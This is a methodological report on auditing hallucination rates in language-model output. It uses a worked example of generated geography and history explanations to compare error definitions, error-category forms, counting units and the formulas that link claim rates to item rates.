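# Estimating hallucination rates in machine-written text by manually auditing random samples

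## What a hallucination audit counts as an error

In a hallucination audit, people read a random sample of machine-written text and count the mistakes. The text comes from a language model, a program that learns to write from a very large body of existing text. A language model can produce a false date as fluently as a true one, and its false or unfounded statements are commonly called *hallucinations*. People who publish datasets of machine-written text, or show such text to customers, run audits to learn how often it contains errors.

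The rest of this report uses one invented example. A team has a language model write 200,000 short explanations, each for a geography or history question with a brief reference answer. For the question about the capital of Australia, the reference answer is "Canberra", and the explanation adds a few sentences of background. Before releasing the dataset, the team has reviewers read 1,000 explanations drawn at random.

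At five minutes each, reading all 200,000 explanations would take about 16,700 hours, or some nine years of one person's working life, while reading the sample takes about 83 hours. Researchers on real projects also sample to save time. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, studied one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles and drew 500 articles at random from a test set of 11,334, because judging the whole set was not feasible. Even that sample required 7,500 judgments, with five summaries per article and three annotators per summary. *Peak-Detector* (2026), which concerns machine-written explanations of peaks in physiological signals, ran an automatic rule check on every explanation but limited human reading to 250 random ones per dataset, citing the "prohibitive cost of exhaustive manual annotation".

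### The basic terms

An *item* is one generated text that a reviewer judges as a whole, in this case one explanation. A *claim* is one checkable statement inside an item, such as "Parliament moved to Canberra in 1927". Most explanations contain several claims. The *population* is the whole set of texts the team samples from, in this case all 200,000 explanations.

In a *random sample*, every item in the population has the same chance of selection, so a small sample can represent the rest. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a collection of advice-seeking prompts, explains that the result of its human checks applies to the whole corpus because the sample was random and the remaining prompts came from the same pipeline.

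The *hallucination rate* is the share of items that contain at least one hallucination under the audit's definition. The team can compute it for the 1,000 sampled explanations but wants the rate for all 200,000, and the two rates can differ by chance. An audit therefore also reports an *upper bound*, the highest error rate still compatible with the result at a stated confidence. At 95% confidence, if the true rate were above the bound, fewer than 5 in 100 random samples would show as few errors as this one did.

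The term "hallucination rate" sometimes refers to a different quantity. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark of factual questions, defines it as incorrect answers divided by all answers that were not fully correct (partial, incorrect or withheld). If a model gets 90 questions out of 100 right, gets 8 wrong and declines 2, its rate by that definition is 8 out of 10, or 80%. An audit of the same 100 answers would give a rate of 8%.

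### Factual correctness and source faithfulness

Reviewers cannot count errors until they know what to check the text against. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) describe a model that reads a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and, when asked where Holmes lives, answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on general question answering might not, because it is true. Liu and colleagues argue that every definition of hallucination includes, usually unstated, a choice of what counts as true and a rule for which source takes precedence when two conflict.

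For an audit the choice is mostly between two criteria. *Factual correctness* is whether what a text says is true of the world. *Source faithfulness* is whether the document or reference supplied with the task supports it. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, wrote the two as formulas that give 1 for a hallucination and 0 for none. In slightly simplified notation:

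$$y_{\text{faith}}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if some claim } c \text{ in } a \text{ has } R\not\models c\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$$y_{\text{fact}}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if some claim } c \text{ in } a \text{ either has } R\models\neg c \text{ or is verifiable but not true}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here *a* is the generated answer (an explanation, in the team's audit), *R* is the reference, and *c* is any claim in *a*. The expression R ⊭ c means that the reference does not give enough evidence for the claim, while R ⊨ ¬c means that the reference contradicts it. A claim is *verifiable* if it states something specific, such as a date, a name or a number, and *true* if the annotators judged it correct. An answer fails on faithfulness if it contains any claim that the reference does not support. It fails on factual correctness if it contains any claim that the reference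 contradicts, or any verifiable claim that is false.

Valjakka and colleagues compare the two on four kinds of answer. With the Canberra question they look like this:

| Kind of answer | Example (reference: "Canberra") | Faithfulness label | Factual label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer alone | "Canberra." | 0 | 0 |
| Correct answer, false detail | "Canberra, where Parliament has sat since 1954." | 1 | 1 |
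| Wrong answer | "Sydney." | 1 | 1 |
| Correct answer, true detail missing from the reference | "Canberra, where Parliament has sat since 1927." | 1 | 0 |

Only the last row divides the criteria. Parliament did move in 1927, but the single word "Canberra" is no evidence for it.

That row matters a great deal for the 200,000 explanations because explanations are meant to add detail. If reviewers checked them only against one-word references, nearly all would fail on faithfulness, and the audit would measure how much the model elaborates. Valjakka and colleagues found that many automatic judges made a similar mistake, flagging correct answers because they added true details. Their annotators started with the reference and consulted outside sources, such as Wikipedia and web searches, when it could not settle a claim. The team's reviewers also need to be able to consult outside sources.

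A correct reference cannot support a false claim, so an explanation that fails on factual correctness also fails on faithfulness. The faithfulness error rate is therefore at least as high as the factual error rate, and the gap between them consists of explanations whose additions are true or too vague to check. This may not hold when the reference is wrong. If the dataset gave "Sydney" by mistake, an explanation that repeated it would be faithful but false. Worse, an explanation that correctly named Canberra would fail on both formulas, because the factual one also counts any contradiction of the reference. The team needs a rule for references that reviewers believe are wrong.

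Faithfulness is the better criterion when a text is supposed to contain only what its source says. *Reconstructing Sepsis Trajectories from Clinical Case Reports using LLMs* (2025) describes an audit of 1,517 clinical events that two models had extracted from 10 case reports. Software matched 1,352 of the events to the reports' wording, and people compared the other 165 with the originals. They found no hallucinated events, which makes this a *clean audit*, one in which reviewers record no errors. Expanded abbreviations and paraphrases did not count as errors. A physician's mistake, faithfully copied, would not have counted either, because the audit checked only whether the events were in the reports.

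### Intrinsic and extrinsic errors

Researchers often sort hallucinations by how they depart from the source. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) calls a hallucination *intrinsic* if it contradicts the source and *extrinsic* if the source neither supports nor contradicts it. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, illustrate both with a question about who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*. The answer "Charles Dickens" is intrinsic because it contradicts the reference. Correctly naming Jane Austen but adding that she completed the manuscript in 1797 is extrinsic if the reference gives no completion date, even though the added claim may well be true.

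Extrinsic hallucinations can therefore be true. Maynez and colleagues called the true ones *factual hallucinations* and considered them acceptable if they improved the summary. In their 2020 study, more than 70% of the single-sentence summaries contained hallucinations, most of them extrinsic, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were wrong. A reviewer who counted every unsupported addition as an error would usually have been right. But that ratio comes from small summarizers of the time, and there is no reason to expect it from a current model writing about well-known capitals and battles.

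Reviewers can neither confirm nor refute some extrinsic claims, such as a remark attributed to a nineteenth-century surveyor that no one can trace. Liu and colleagues allow three verdicts on a claim (true, false, unknown) and do not count the unknown ones as hallucinations. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) does count them, treating an untraceable quotation from a real person as a fabrication even though nobody can disprove it. I expect this difference to affect results most on history questions, where invented anecdotes are easy to write and hard to refute. A separate "could not verify" box on the audit form at least records how many such cases there are.

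### Whether every false statement is a hallucination

Everyone agrees that some errors, such as misspellings, are not hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) treat hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, a special case of the errors a model can make. People disagree about whether to count false statements that are hedged or that the model had good reason to produce.

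Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, argue that "hallucination" should refer only to confident errors, because "I am not sure, but maybe 1954" alerts the reader to a possible error, while a flat "1954" gives no cue to check. The field has not settled on this definition. Kim and colleagues found that only 35% of 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought hallucination should be distinguished from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 reported having made the distinction in their own work.

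*HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026) turned the confident-error view into rules for human annotators, who labelled the answers of 17 models to 827 questions in Arabic. Under these rules, a wrong answer is a hallucination if the model states it as fact or opens with "many people believe", which sounds like a hedge but still conveys the claim. A wrong answer given cautiously is an error but not a hallucination, and an answer of "I don't know" is not a hallucination either.

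How an audit labels a response with a correct main answer but a wrong detail has large consequences for explanations. The HalluScore annotators label such a response "no hallucination" and record the faulty words separately. Valjakka and colleagues mark "Paris, founded in 1887" as a hallucination, since a correct main answer does not excuse a false detail. The HalluScore rule is defensible for short answers, where the main answer is most of what the reader wants. It would be a poor choice for the team's dataset, because the reference already supplies the main answer and the mistakes worth finding are in the sentences around it.

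There are reasonable arguments both for and against counting a hedged falsehood as an error. Kalai and colleagues argue that models learn to bluff when tests give no credit for admitting doubt, and an audit that scores "perhaps 1954" exactly like "1954" has that fault. But if an audit excuses every hedged falsehood, a model can pass just by putting "perhaps" in front of its dates. People also tend to drop hedges when they copy a claim out of a dataset.

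Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, define a hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's training data or with the input, whether or not the output is true. If a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked today where the latest Summer Olympics were held, the answer "Tokyo" is false, because Paris hosted the 2024 games, but it is not a hallucination. A true answer can also be a hallucination, as when a supplied document places the 2024 games on Mars and the model answers "Paris". The distinction is useful to people who build models, because outdated knowledge and invention need different fixes. Reviewers can rarely apply it to finished text, since they cannot search the training data. An explanation that calls Kazakhstan's capital by its former name, Nur-Sultan, misinforms readers whether the name came from outdated training data or was invented.

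Kim and colleagues' finer categories raise a similar difficulty. They separate errors that the model corrects when someone rephrases the question from errors that persist through every rephrasing, and they recommend about ten rephrasings per question. Reviewers in an audit can't run this test because they have only the text, but they can still note whether a false claim is explicitly hedged.

### One explanation, several counts

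Suppose the sample contains this explanation for the Canberra question: "The capital of Australia is Canberra. Parliament moved there from Melbourne in 1927. The city follows a plan by the British architect Walter Burley Griffin. It is perhaps Australia's second-largest city." The first two sentences are true. Griffin was American, and several Australian cities are larger than Canberra. Treating each sentence as one claim, the count depends on the rule:

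| Rule | Claims counted | Item counts as hallucinated? |
|---|---|---|
| Any claim the reference does not support | 3 | Yes |
| Any false claim, hedged or not | 2 | Yes |
| Only false claims stated without a hedge | 1 | Yes |
| Only claims that contradict the reference | 0 | No |
| HalluScore rules | 1, recorded separately | No |

Without the sentence about Griffin, the item also passes the third rule. If the sentence about size is removed too, the item fails only the faithfulness rule, because of a date that is correct.

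Differences like these change the headline rate. *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025) reports a check of 40 random machine-written training answers, judged by a language model instead of people. Eleven answers (27.5%) contained a clearly false or fabricated claim. Including errors the judge was only moderately confident about, such as a wrong accreditation body, raised the count to 16 (40%). Both counts come from the same 40 answers, so sampling chance cannot explain the gap.

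For the 200,000 explanations, the team uses factual correctness as the standard. An explanation counts as hallucinated if it contains at least one specific false claim, whether confident or hedged. Reviewers mark hedged claims so that readers who prefer the narrower definition can exclude them.

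## Which error categories to check, and what they leave out

Audit forms usually list *error categories*, named kinds of mistake such as a wrong date, because a reviewer told only to find false claims has to work out alone where to look. *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems* (Craig Thomson and Ehud Reiter, 2020) contains an influential list for basketball reports that programs generated from tables of game statistics. Annotators marked every error they found and put it under one of six headings: incorrect number, incorrect name, incorrect word, misleading context, not checkable, or other.

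A basketball report is full of numbers, but a team with 200,000 explanations about geography and history is more likely to think first of places, dates and names. Suppose the first draft of its form has four categories: geography, dates, entity names (people, organisations, works and anything else with a proper name) and logical coherence.

### Decision rules for the four categories

Each category needs a rule that two reviewers would apply in the same way, and reviewers need to know what evidence settles the matter.

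| Category | Reviewers mark an error when | Evidence they need | Clear error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | a place, border or spatial relation is wrong at the level of detail stated | an atlas or gazetteer, plus a historical map for past borders | "Canberra lies in Victoria." |
| Dates | a date, duration or order of events disagrees with every reliable source, after conversion to one calendar | a reference work that gives the date and its calendar | "Parliament moved to Canberra in 1954." |
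| Entity names | the name belongs to someone or something of which the claim is not true | an encyclopedia entry and a list of alternative names | "The city follows a plan by Edwin Lutyens." |
| Logical coherence | two statements cannot both be true, or a conclusion does not follow from the reasons given | the question and the explanation | "Parliament moved from Melbourne in 1927. It had never met in Melbourne." |

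Reviewers can judge coherence from the text alone. Xu and colleagues likewise put internal contradictions in the half of their typology that requires no outside facts. Reviewers have to look up places, dates and names, because a wrong one can still read well. Someone who skips the search is only judging whether "Victoria" or "Lutyens" sounds plausible, and language models are good at producing plausible details.

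The clear errors give little trouble. Most arguments between reviewers will be about cases like the following.

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) used software to compare models' short answers with lists of accepted ones. Two annotators then checked 500 answers that the models had given with at least 95% confidence and the software had marked wrong. One answer gave Winston Churchill's birthplace as Woodstock, while the reference answer was Blenheim Palace. Because the palace is at Woodstock, the rubric classes this as an ambiguity about the level of detail, not a falsehood.

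A sentence in an explanation passes if it is true, even if it is less exact than the reference. "Churchill came from Woodstock" and "Churchill came from Oxfordshire" both pass. "Churchill came from Oxford" is false, because Blenheim Palace is in the same county as Oxford but not in the city. If the question asked for the name of the palace, an explanation that offers only "Woodstock" has left out the answer, which is a different fault from saying something false.

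Only 3 of the 500 answers were ambiguous in this way. Another 2 were aliases missing from the list, 2 came from faulty extraction by the software, and 493 were plain falsehoods. Huang and colleagues sampled from answers that already looked wrong, so these figures may understate how much hard cases matter in other audits. In an audit of good text, reviewers might flag three explanations in 1,000, and a single case like Woodstock would then make up a third of the count. The team should therefore settle the rules for such cases before anyone starts reading.

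**Calendars and disputed dates.** George Washington was born on 22 February 1732 in the modern calendar, but on 11 February 1731 in the one then used in Virginia, where the new year began in March. A reviewer who knows only the modern date will think 1731 is wrong. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026), a collection of Arabic questions and machine-written answers, had the same problem with the Islamic (Hijri) and Gregorian calendars. Its annotators accepted either date if both identified the same event. The team can adopt that rule, except that a date labelled with the wrong calendar is an error.

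Historians sometimes disagree about dates. Reference works put Genghis Khan's birth in 1155, 1162 or 1167. Bekhouche and colleagues revised or dropped questions that had several defensible answers, but the team cannot do this for details that the model added. A workable rule is to accept any date that a standard reference work lists as possible and to note that it is disputed. An explanation that gave 1190 as his birth year would still be wrong.

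**Aliases.** An alias is a different name for the right person. One example from Huang and colleagues is "Khalil Gibran" for Kahlil Gibran, a spelling missing from their list of accepted answers. They gave annotators all the known aliases along with each answer, which would also help the team's reviewers. Bekhouche and colleagues also accepted differences in transliteration, which matter for any question about a ​place or person whose name comes from another script.

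Confusing two things that share a name is harder to spot because the name is correct. For example, an explanation might name Tbilisi as the capital of Georgia and add that Georgia ratified the United States Constitution in 1788. The American state did ratify it that year, so a search for "Georgia 1788" will seem to confirm the sentence. Reviewers have to check that the source is about the same Georgia.

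A text can make **true statements that do not support its conclusion**. For example, it might say, "Canberra lies inland. It has a large artificial lake. That is why it became the capital." The first two sentences are true, and Canberra is the capital, but a lake is no reason to make a city the capital. A reviewer can see this without looking anything up.

It is less clear whether the explanation counts as hallucinated, because the team's definition requires a specific false claim. A contradiction always meets that definition, since at least one of the two statements must be false even if the reviewer cannot tell which, but weak reasoning might not. In this example, "that is why" makes a causal claim, which is false because the site was a compromise between Sydney and Melbourne and the lake came decades later. However, the reviewer has to consult a source to establish that, and is then checking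 a cause as well as coherence. The team can count contradictions and refuted causal claims towards the hallucination rate and record other weak reasoning separately.

### What the four categories leave out

The two false claims in the earlier Canberra explanation, about Griffin's nationality and the city's size, do not fit the draft form well, because Griffin's name is right and the claim about size is a population ranking. One reviewer might still put them under "entity names" and "geography", while another might reasonably pass the explanation after finding no wrong place, date or name and no contradiction.

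At least six kinds of error have no clear home on the form:

| Kind of error | Example | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | "Canberra has two million residents." | It has about half a million. |
| Relation or role | "Edmund Barton was Australia's first governor-general." | Barton was the first prime minister. |
| Cause | "Parliament left Melbourne because of an earthquake." | The constitution required a capital in New South Wales. |
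| Invented quotation or citation | A remark from a Griffin diary that no archive holds | Nobody can trace the source. |
| Overgeneralisation | "Federations always build a new city as their capital." | Germany and Switzerland did not. |
| Omission | "Parliament House in Canberra opened in 1988." | This is true, but Parliament had already met in an earlier building there since 1927. |

The omission differs from the others because the sentence is true, though a reader could still wrongly conclude that Parliament arrived in 1988. Xu and colleagues include omission among their 11 categories, but only for tasks that require a complete account of a source, such as paraphrasing. An explanation doesn't have to be complete, and almost any short text leaves something out. The team can record seriously misleading omissions without counting them in the hallucination rate.

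How much the gaps matter depends on how often such errors occur. In *FactNet*, Shen, Lai and colleagues (2026) turned 2,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, into questions such as when Albert Einstein was born. They put these to GPT-4o, a 2024 model, without giving it any documents. On the English questions, it was wrong on 34.2% of facts about dates and periods, 31.7% of facts about people and organisations, 16.5% of quantities and 12.8% of locations. Geography, the first category on the team's form, had the lowest error rate.

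Shen and colleagues also sorted the wrong answers by type of error. In 34% the model had confused related entities with similar names, in 28% it had substituted one date for another (such as a death date for a birth date), and in 24% it had distorted a number. The remaining 14% included invented values with no apparent origin. Boxes for names and dates would cover 62% of these errors, but the team has no box for the 24% that involved numbers. The proportions partly reflect the study's design, because Shen and colleagues chose equal numbers of facts of each kind. Explanations that mention few figures would contain fewer number errors.

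In medicine the four categories would do much worse. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, had a clinician confirm 59 distinct errors in machine-written answers about heart disease:

| Type of error | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong numeric threshold, such as a dose or cut-off | 25 | 42.4% |
| Recommendation made stronger, weaker or reversed | 14 | 23.7% |
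| Wrong official grade of recommendation or evidence | 8 | 13.6% |
| Advice extended to too many or too few patients | 6 | 10.2% |
| Guideline cited for something it does not contain | 6 | 10.2% |

None of these types covers wrong places, dates or names, or contradictions within the answer, so reviewers who kept strictly to the team's form could have read all 59 and reported nothing. The shares cover only claims that an automatic checker had already flagged, so they may overstate how common the errors it was good at finding are. Even so, a list that suits history questions can be nearly useless for another subject.

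HalluTruthQA-4K is nearer to the team's dataset. Of its 4,000 questions, 1,000 are about history and 1,000 about geography, with the rest on science and Islamic knowledge. A single small model, Fanar-1-9B-Instruct, wrote all the answers. Bekhouche and colleagues' typology has five broad types of error, which they divide into 21 narrower ones:

| Broad type | Share of erroneous passages | Narrower types | Covered by the team's form |
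|---|---|---|---|
| Factual contradiction | 58.9% | Entity, date, number, location, role, event, cause, definition | Entity, date, location |
| Context inconsistency | 27.4% | Unsupported claim, mismatched citation, wrong source, over-specific detail | None |
| Factual fabrication | 11.1% | Invented entity, source, event or explanation | Invented entity, perhaps |
| Nonsensical or irrelevant answer | 1.5% | Irrelevant, unintelligible | None |
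| Logical inconsistency | 1.1% | Invalid inference, self-contradiction, wrongly denying something true | Invalid inference, self-contradiction |

The team's form covers five or six of the 21 categories. Logical errors were the rarest broad type, so coherence, the easiest category to check, might turn up the fewest errors. The answers were short, though, averaging about 36 words when they contained an error and 27 when they did not. An explanation of several sentences leaves more room for contradictions.

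The mix of errors also changed with the subject. Fabrication accounted for 28.7% of the erroneous passages in geography, compared with 11.1% overall, while factual contradictions made up 79.8% in history and 92.6% in science. A team auditing answers about geography should tell reviewers to look for things that do not exist, as well as real places in the wrong location. Checking whether a place exists takes a different kind of search, because atlases don't list imaginary places.

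### An audit with nine error types

In *Can LLMs Produce Faithful Explanations For Fact-checking?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) show how much reviewers can find with a longer list of error categories. They audited explanations of why political claims were true, false or half-true. Each explanation was supposed to follow from evidence supplied with the claim, so the criterion was source faithfulness. The claims came from PolitiHop, a dataset where reaching a verdict requires combining several pieces of evidence. GPT-3.5-Turbo, now several generations old, wrote the explanations.

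Six of the nine error types were intrinsic and extrinsic versions of entity, event and noun-phrase errors. One claim was that the comedian Jeff Foxworthy had written a list of political jokes, but according to the evidence, Fritz Edmunds wrote it. Crediting the list to "Fritz Foxworthy" would be an intrinsic entity error, and crediting it to Elon Musk would be an extrinsic one. Noun-phrase errors concern descriptions. For example, "a mysterious user" is an error if nothing in the evidence describes the user as mysterious.

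The last three types were faulty reasoning, overgeneralisation and irrelevant evidence. Four crowd workers who had passed two qualification tests checked the explanations sentence by sentence against the list. Their agreement with one author was 0.69 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Kim, Lee and colleagues compared four ways of producing an explanation, with 20 samples in the human check:

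| Method | Explanations with no error | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the explanation directly ("zero-shot") | 20% | 25 |
| Asking the model to reason first | 5% | 42 |
| Having one model criticise and revise its own text | 20% | 32 |
| Having several models debate the errors before a revision | 30% | 17 |

With direct prompting, 80% of the explanations were unfaithful. But when GPT-4 Turbo, acting as an automatic judge, rated faithfulness from 1 to 5 on the full test set of 445 claims, the directly prompted explanations averaged between 4.70 and 4.92 across four versions of the instructions. Explanations written after a reasoning step scored higher still under three of the four versions, although people had accepted only one in 20 of them.

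Some of the gap arises because people failed an explanation for a single error of any type, whereas a judge can take off one point for a small slip. But if the judge gave whole-number scores, an average of 4.70 means that at least 70% of the explanations received full marks. Its scores also had almost no relation to the human verdicts. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 when two orderings match and near 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.008 for whole explanations and 0.105 for single sentences. Adding the list of error types to the instructions helped the judge too, but tau rose only to 0.128 for whole explanations and 0.150 for single sentences.

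The 80% figure is 16 explanations out of 20, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from the mid-fifties to the mid-nineties. The apparent advantage of debate over direct prompting is two explanations. The figure also counts problems other than false statements. Kim, Lee and colleagues' example of irrelevant evidence is a sentence about Foxworthy's fame for "You might be a redneck if" jokes, which is true and is in the evidence. It would not count under the team's definition. Current models can be expected to do better than GPT-3.5-Turbo did. The result that carries over to other audits is that reviewers who worked sentence by sentence with a detailed list found problems in texts that an automatic judge had rated nearly perfect.

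### How a list changes what reviewers find

Kim, Lee and colleagues did not have people check the same texts without the list, so they cannot separate the list's effect from that of careful reading. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating the two in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*. They studied a system that answers questions about scientific papers using Mixtral 8x7B, an openly available model, and passages retrieved from the papers.

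To build the list of error categories, two scientists first wrote 68 questions about their own papers and commented on the system's answers. The scientists and the system's developer then labelled each comment with the problem it described. Of the 49 resulting labels, 20 came from both sides, 15 only from the scientists and 14 only from the developer. The developer focused more on how the system extracted information, and the scientists on scholarly quality. Either side alone would have missed more than a quarter of the labels. The whole research group merged the labels into a list, which has 20 error patterns in seven categories after some later additions.

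Ten other scientists then tested it. Each chose three papers they had written, asked 12 questions about them and reviewed the answers in a two-hour session. In the first part they criticised the answers freely. In the second they worked through questions based on the list. The table gives the number of scientists who noted certain errors in each part:

| Error | Without the list | With the list |
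|---|---|---|
| Invented or faulty citation details | 1 | 8 |
| Invented page, section or table numbers | 1 | 2 |
| Invented or wrongly defined terms | 1 | 0 |
| Invented numerical data | 1 | 0 |
| Right concept, wrong details | 8 | 2 |
| Misinterpretation of the paper | 10 | 0 |

The second column appears to count mainly what the scientists added, since all ten had already noted misinterpretations. Citation errors stand out. These people were reading about their own papers, and yet only one of them noticed a faulty citation unprompted, because it got the reader's own name wrong. When the list asked about citations, eight reported errors in them. (The accompanying text names only five of the eight.)

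The list always came second, so some of the increase may be due to a second look. But a second look alone should also have increased reports of other rarely noticed errors. Reports of invented terms and invented numbers had as much room to rise and did not, although the answers may have contained few such errors. Ten people are too few to settle the matter. Most likely, a specific question about citations led the scientists to check something they would otherwise have skipped.

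If naming a category makes reviewers find more errors of that kind, leaving it off the form will lower the count without any change in the text. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 sampled explanations contain a false claim, and in 5 of those the only false claims are numbers. Reviewers who apply the form's four categories perfectly, and record nothing else, will report 15. If all 20 were wrong only about numbers, roles or causes, the same reviewers would report no errors. Reading 10,000 explanations with the same form would still miss these kinds of errors. A team that reports "no errors found" should therefore publish the form along with the result.

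Even lists of error categories written by experts have gaps. During the free part of the session, the ten scientists found three kinds of invented content that were missing from the original list: equations, technical properties, and general scientific background or related literature. Martin-Boyle and colleagues then added all three. The scientists might not have recorded those errors if they had started with the list and looked for nothing else.

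### Agreement on types and the case for "other"

Giving reviewers a very long list of error categories has two drawbacks. It takes more time to check, and the team has budgeted five minutes per explanation, while the scientists had about ten minutes per answer (two hours for 12). Reviewers also find it harder to agree on the type of an error than on whether there is one.

In *HIVE*, a study of automatic hallucination detection, Zhao, Yu and Zhao (2026) had two annotators label 120 short answers without seeing the automatic labels. The annotators agreed on whether an answer was hallucinated in 113 of the 120 cases (94.17%). Their agreement on the type of hallucination was lower, and Zhao and colleagues treated the types only as supplementary information. In HalluTruthQA-4K, Cohen's kappa between the first expert and a second reviewer was 0.92 for whether an answer contained a hallucination,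 0.86 for the broad type and 0.80 for the narrow type.

Software also has trouble telling types of hallucination apart. The larger detection model that Xu and colleagues trained was right about whether a hallucination was present 89.10% of the time, but about which of the 11 types it was only 83.05% of the time. It often confused misremembered facts with misinterpreted ones.

The categories overlap, so reviewers will unavoidably disagree about how to classify some errors. "Parliament moved to Canberra from Sydney in 1927" contains one mistake, since the move was from Melbourne. One reviewer may call it a geography error, another a wrong name, and a third a wrongly described event. Their disagreement doesn't affect the hallucination rate, which depends only on whether the sentence is false, and all three agree that it is.

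On the form, reviewers should therefore first record whether the explanation contains any specific false claim, and then what kind. They can tick more than one category, but the explanation still counts once. If they had to choose a category before recording an error, a false claim that fits no obvious category might go uncounted.

For the same reason, the list needs an open "other" category with space for a short description. Thomson and Reiter included one in 2020. The team could use it to record the error about Griffin's nationality, along with errors nobody has thought of yet. The free part of Martin-Boyle and colleagues' sessions turned up errors of that second kind. Their order of work is worth copying where time allows. Reviewers read once for anything false, then go through the list.

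An "other" box cannot replace the named categories, however. The scientists in the free part of the session could mention any error, yet nine of the ten did not mention citations. The form should name errors that are common or that reviewers tend to skip. For the 200,000 explanations, the published shares are a strong reason to add quantities as a category. The form should also include roles and relations, causes, and quotations and citations. False overgeneralisations can go under "other", while omissions and weak reasoning go in a separate box outside the hallucination rate.

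A short pilot will show whether the list covers the errors reviewers find. If reviewers try the form on 50 explanations and write "wrong nationality" under "other" four times, the description of roles and relations probably needs to be clearer. The team should make such changes before the main audit begins. If it adds a category halfway through, reviewers will have checked the first 500 explanations less thoroughly for that kind of error than the last 500.

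## What is counted, and which texts a random sample speaks for

After reviewers mark the false claims in 1,000 explanations, the error rate depends on whether the team counts explanations, sentences or claims. For example, one four-sentence explanation wrongly calls Walter Burley Griffin British and Canberra Australia's second-largest city. It counts as one flawed explanation out of one (100%). Two of its four sentences (50%) contain an error, and two of its eight claims (25%) are false. The sentence about the city's plan makes three claims (Griffin drew it, he was an architect, he was British), and only the last is false. The sentence about Parliament makes three true claims (it moved to Canberra, it came from Melbourne, the year was 1927). The other two sentences make one claim each, and the one about Canberra's size is false.

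### Items, sentences and claims

The item rate is the most useful figure for someone who will read or delete whole explanations, although longer texts have more chances to fail. The claim rate accounts for length, but a model can lower it by padding. If the Canberra explanation added eight obvious truths, such as "Australia is a country", its claim rate would fall from 25% to 12.5% while still misleading readers just as much. Sentences are the easiest unit to count, but the sentence rate depends on punctuation, so joining a true sentence to a false one with "and" raises it.

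Counting claims also takes a lot of time. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) built *HALLUHARD*, a benchmark of conversations about law, medicine, research and coding. To test their automatic judge, they had two postgraduate students extract and check the claims in ten answers about research papers. The students took around ten hours to work through just over 120 claims, because they had to understand the papers first.

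The unit can change a comparison between models. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart for the GPT-5 models of August 2025, gives both kinds of rate:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
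| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

o3's hallucination rate is 2.8 times that of gpt-5-thinking when counted by claim and 4.6 times when counted by response. o3 also does slightly better than GPT-4o by claim but slightly worse by response. Response length explains only part of the difference between the two measures, because the response column also leaves out minor errors.

Mixing units in one average is harder to defend. Fan and colleagues counted hallucinated claims in law, research and medicine but hallucinated responses in coding, then averaged the four rates. For Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, the rates were 29.2% of claims in medicine and 29.0% of responses in coding. If 29.2% of claims are wrong and a response makes five independent claims, about 82% of responses contain an error. The model was therefore probably far more reliable at coding than the average suggests.

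### From a claim rate to an item rate

That 82% comes from a short formula. Suppose each claim is false with probability *q*, and an explanation contains *k* claims whose errors are independent, so that one false claim makes another neither more nor less likely. Each claim is true with probability 1 − *q*, and all *k* are true with probability (1 − *q*)^*k*. In every other case the explanation contains at least one false claim:

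$$\text{item rate}=1-(1-q)^k$$

With *q* = 0.5% and *k* = 8, the item rate is 1 − 0.995⁸, or 3.9%. So if one claim in 200 is false, roughly one explanation in 25 is flawed. If the explanations were twice as long, with 16 claims each, the rate would be 7.7%.

Errors are seldom independent, though. A model that confuses the country of Georgia with the American state may get the date, the neighbours and the largest city wrong in the same explanation. The team's 1,000 explanations contain eight claims each, or 8,000 in total, so a claim rate of 0.5% means 40 false claims. If the errors were independent, they would fall in about 39 explanations. If they came in groups of four, they would fall in only 10, for an item rate of 1%.

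A second formula holds whether or not the errors are independent:

$$\text{item rate}=\frac{\text{false claims per item}}{\text{false claims per flawed item}}$$

Here the numerator is 0.04 and the denominator is between 1 and 8, so the item rate must be between 0.5% and 4%. The independence formula gives a figure near the top of that range.

Errors can bunch even when one does not cause another. Suppose 5% of the questions concern obscure places, where 10% of claims are false, and all other claims are true. The overall claim rate is still 0.5%. But 57% of the explanations about obscure places contain an error, so the item rate is 2.8%, compared with 3.9% without bunching.

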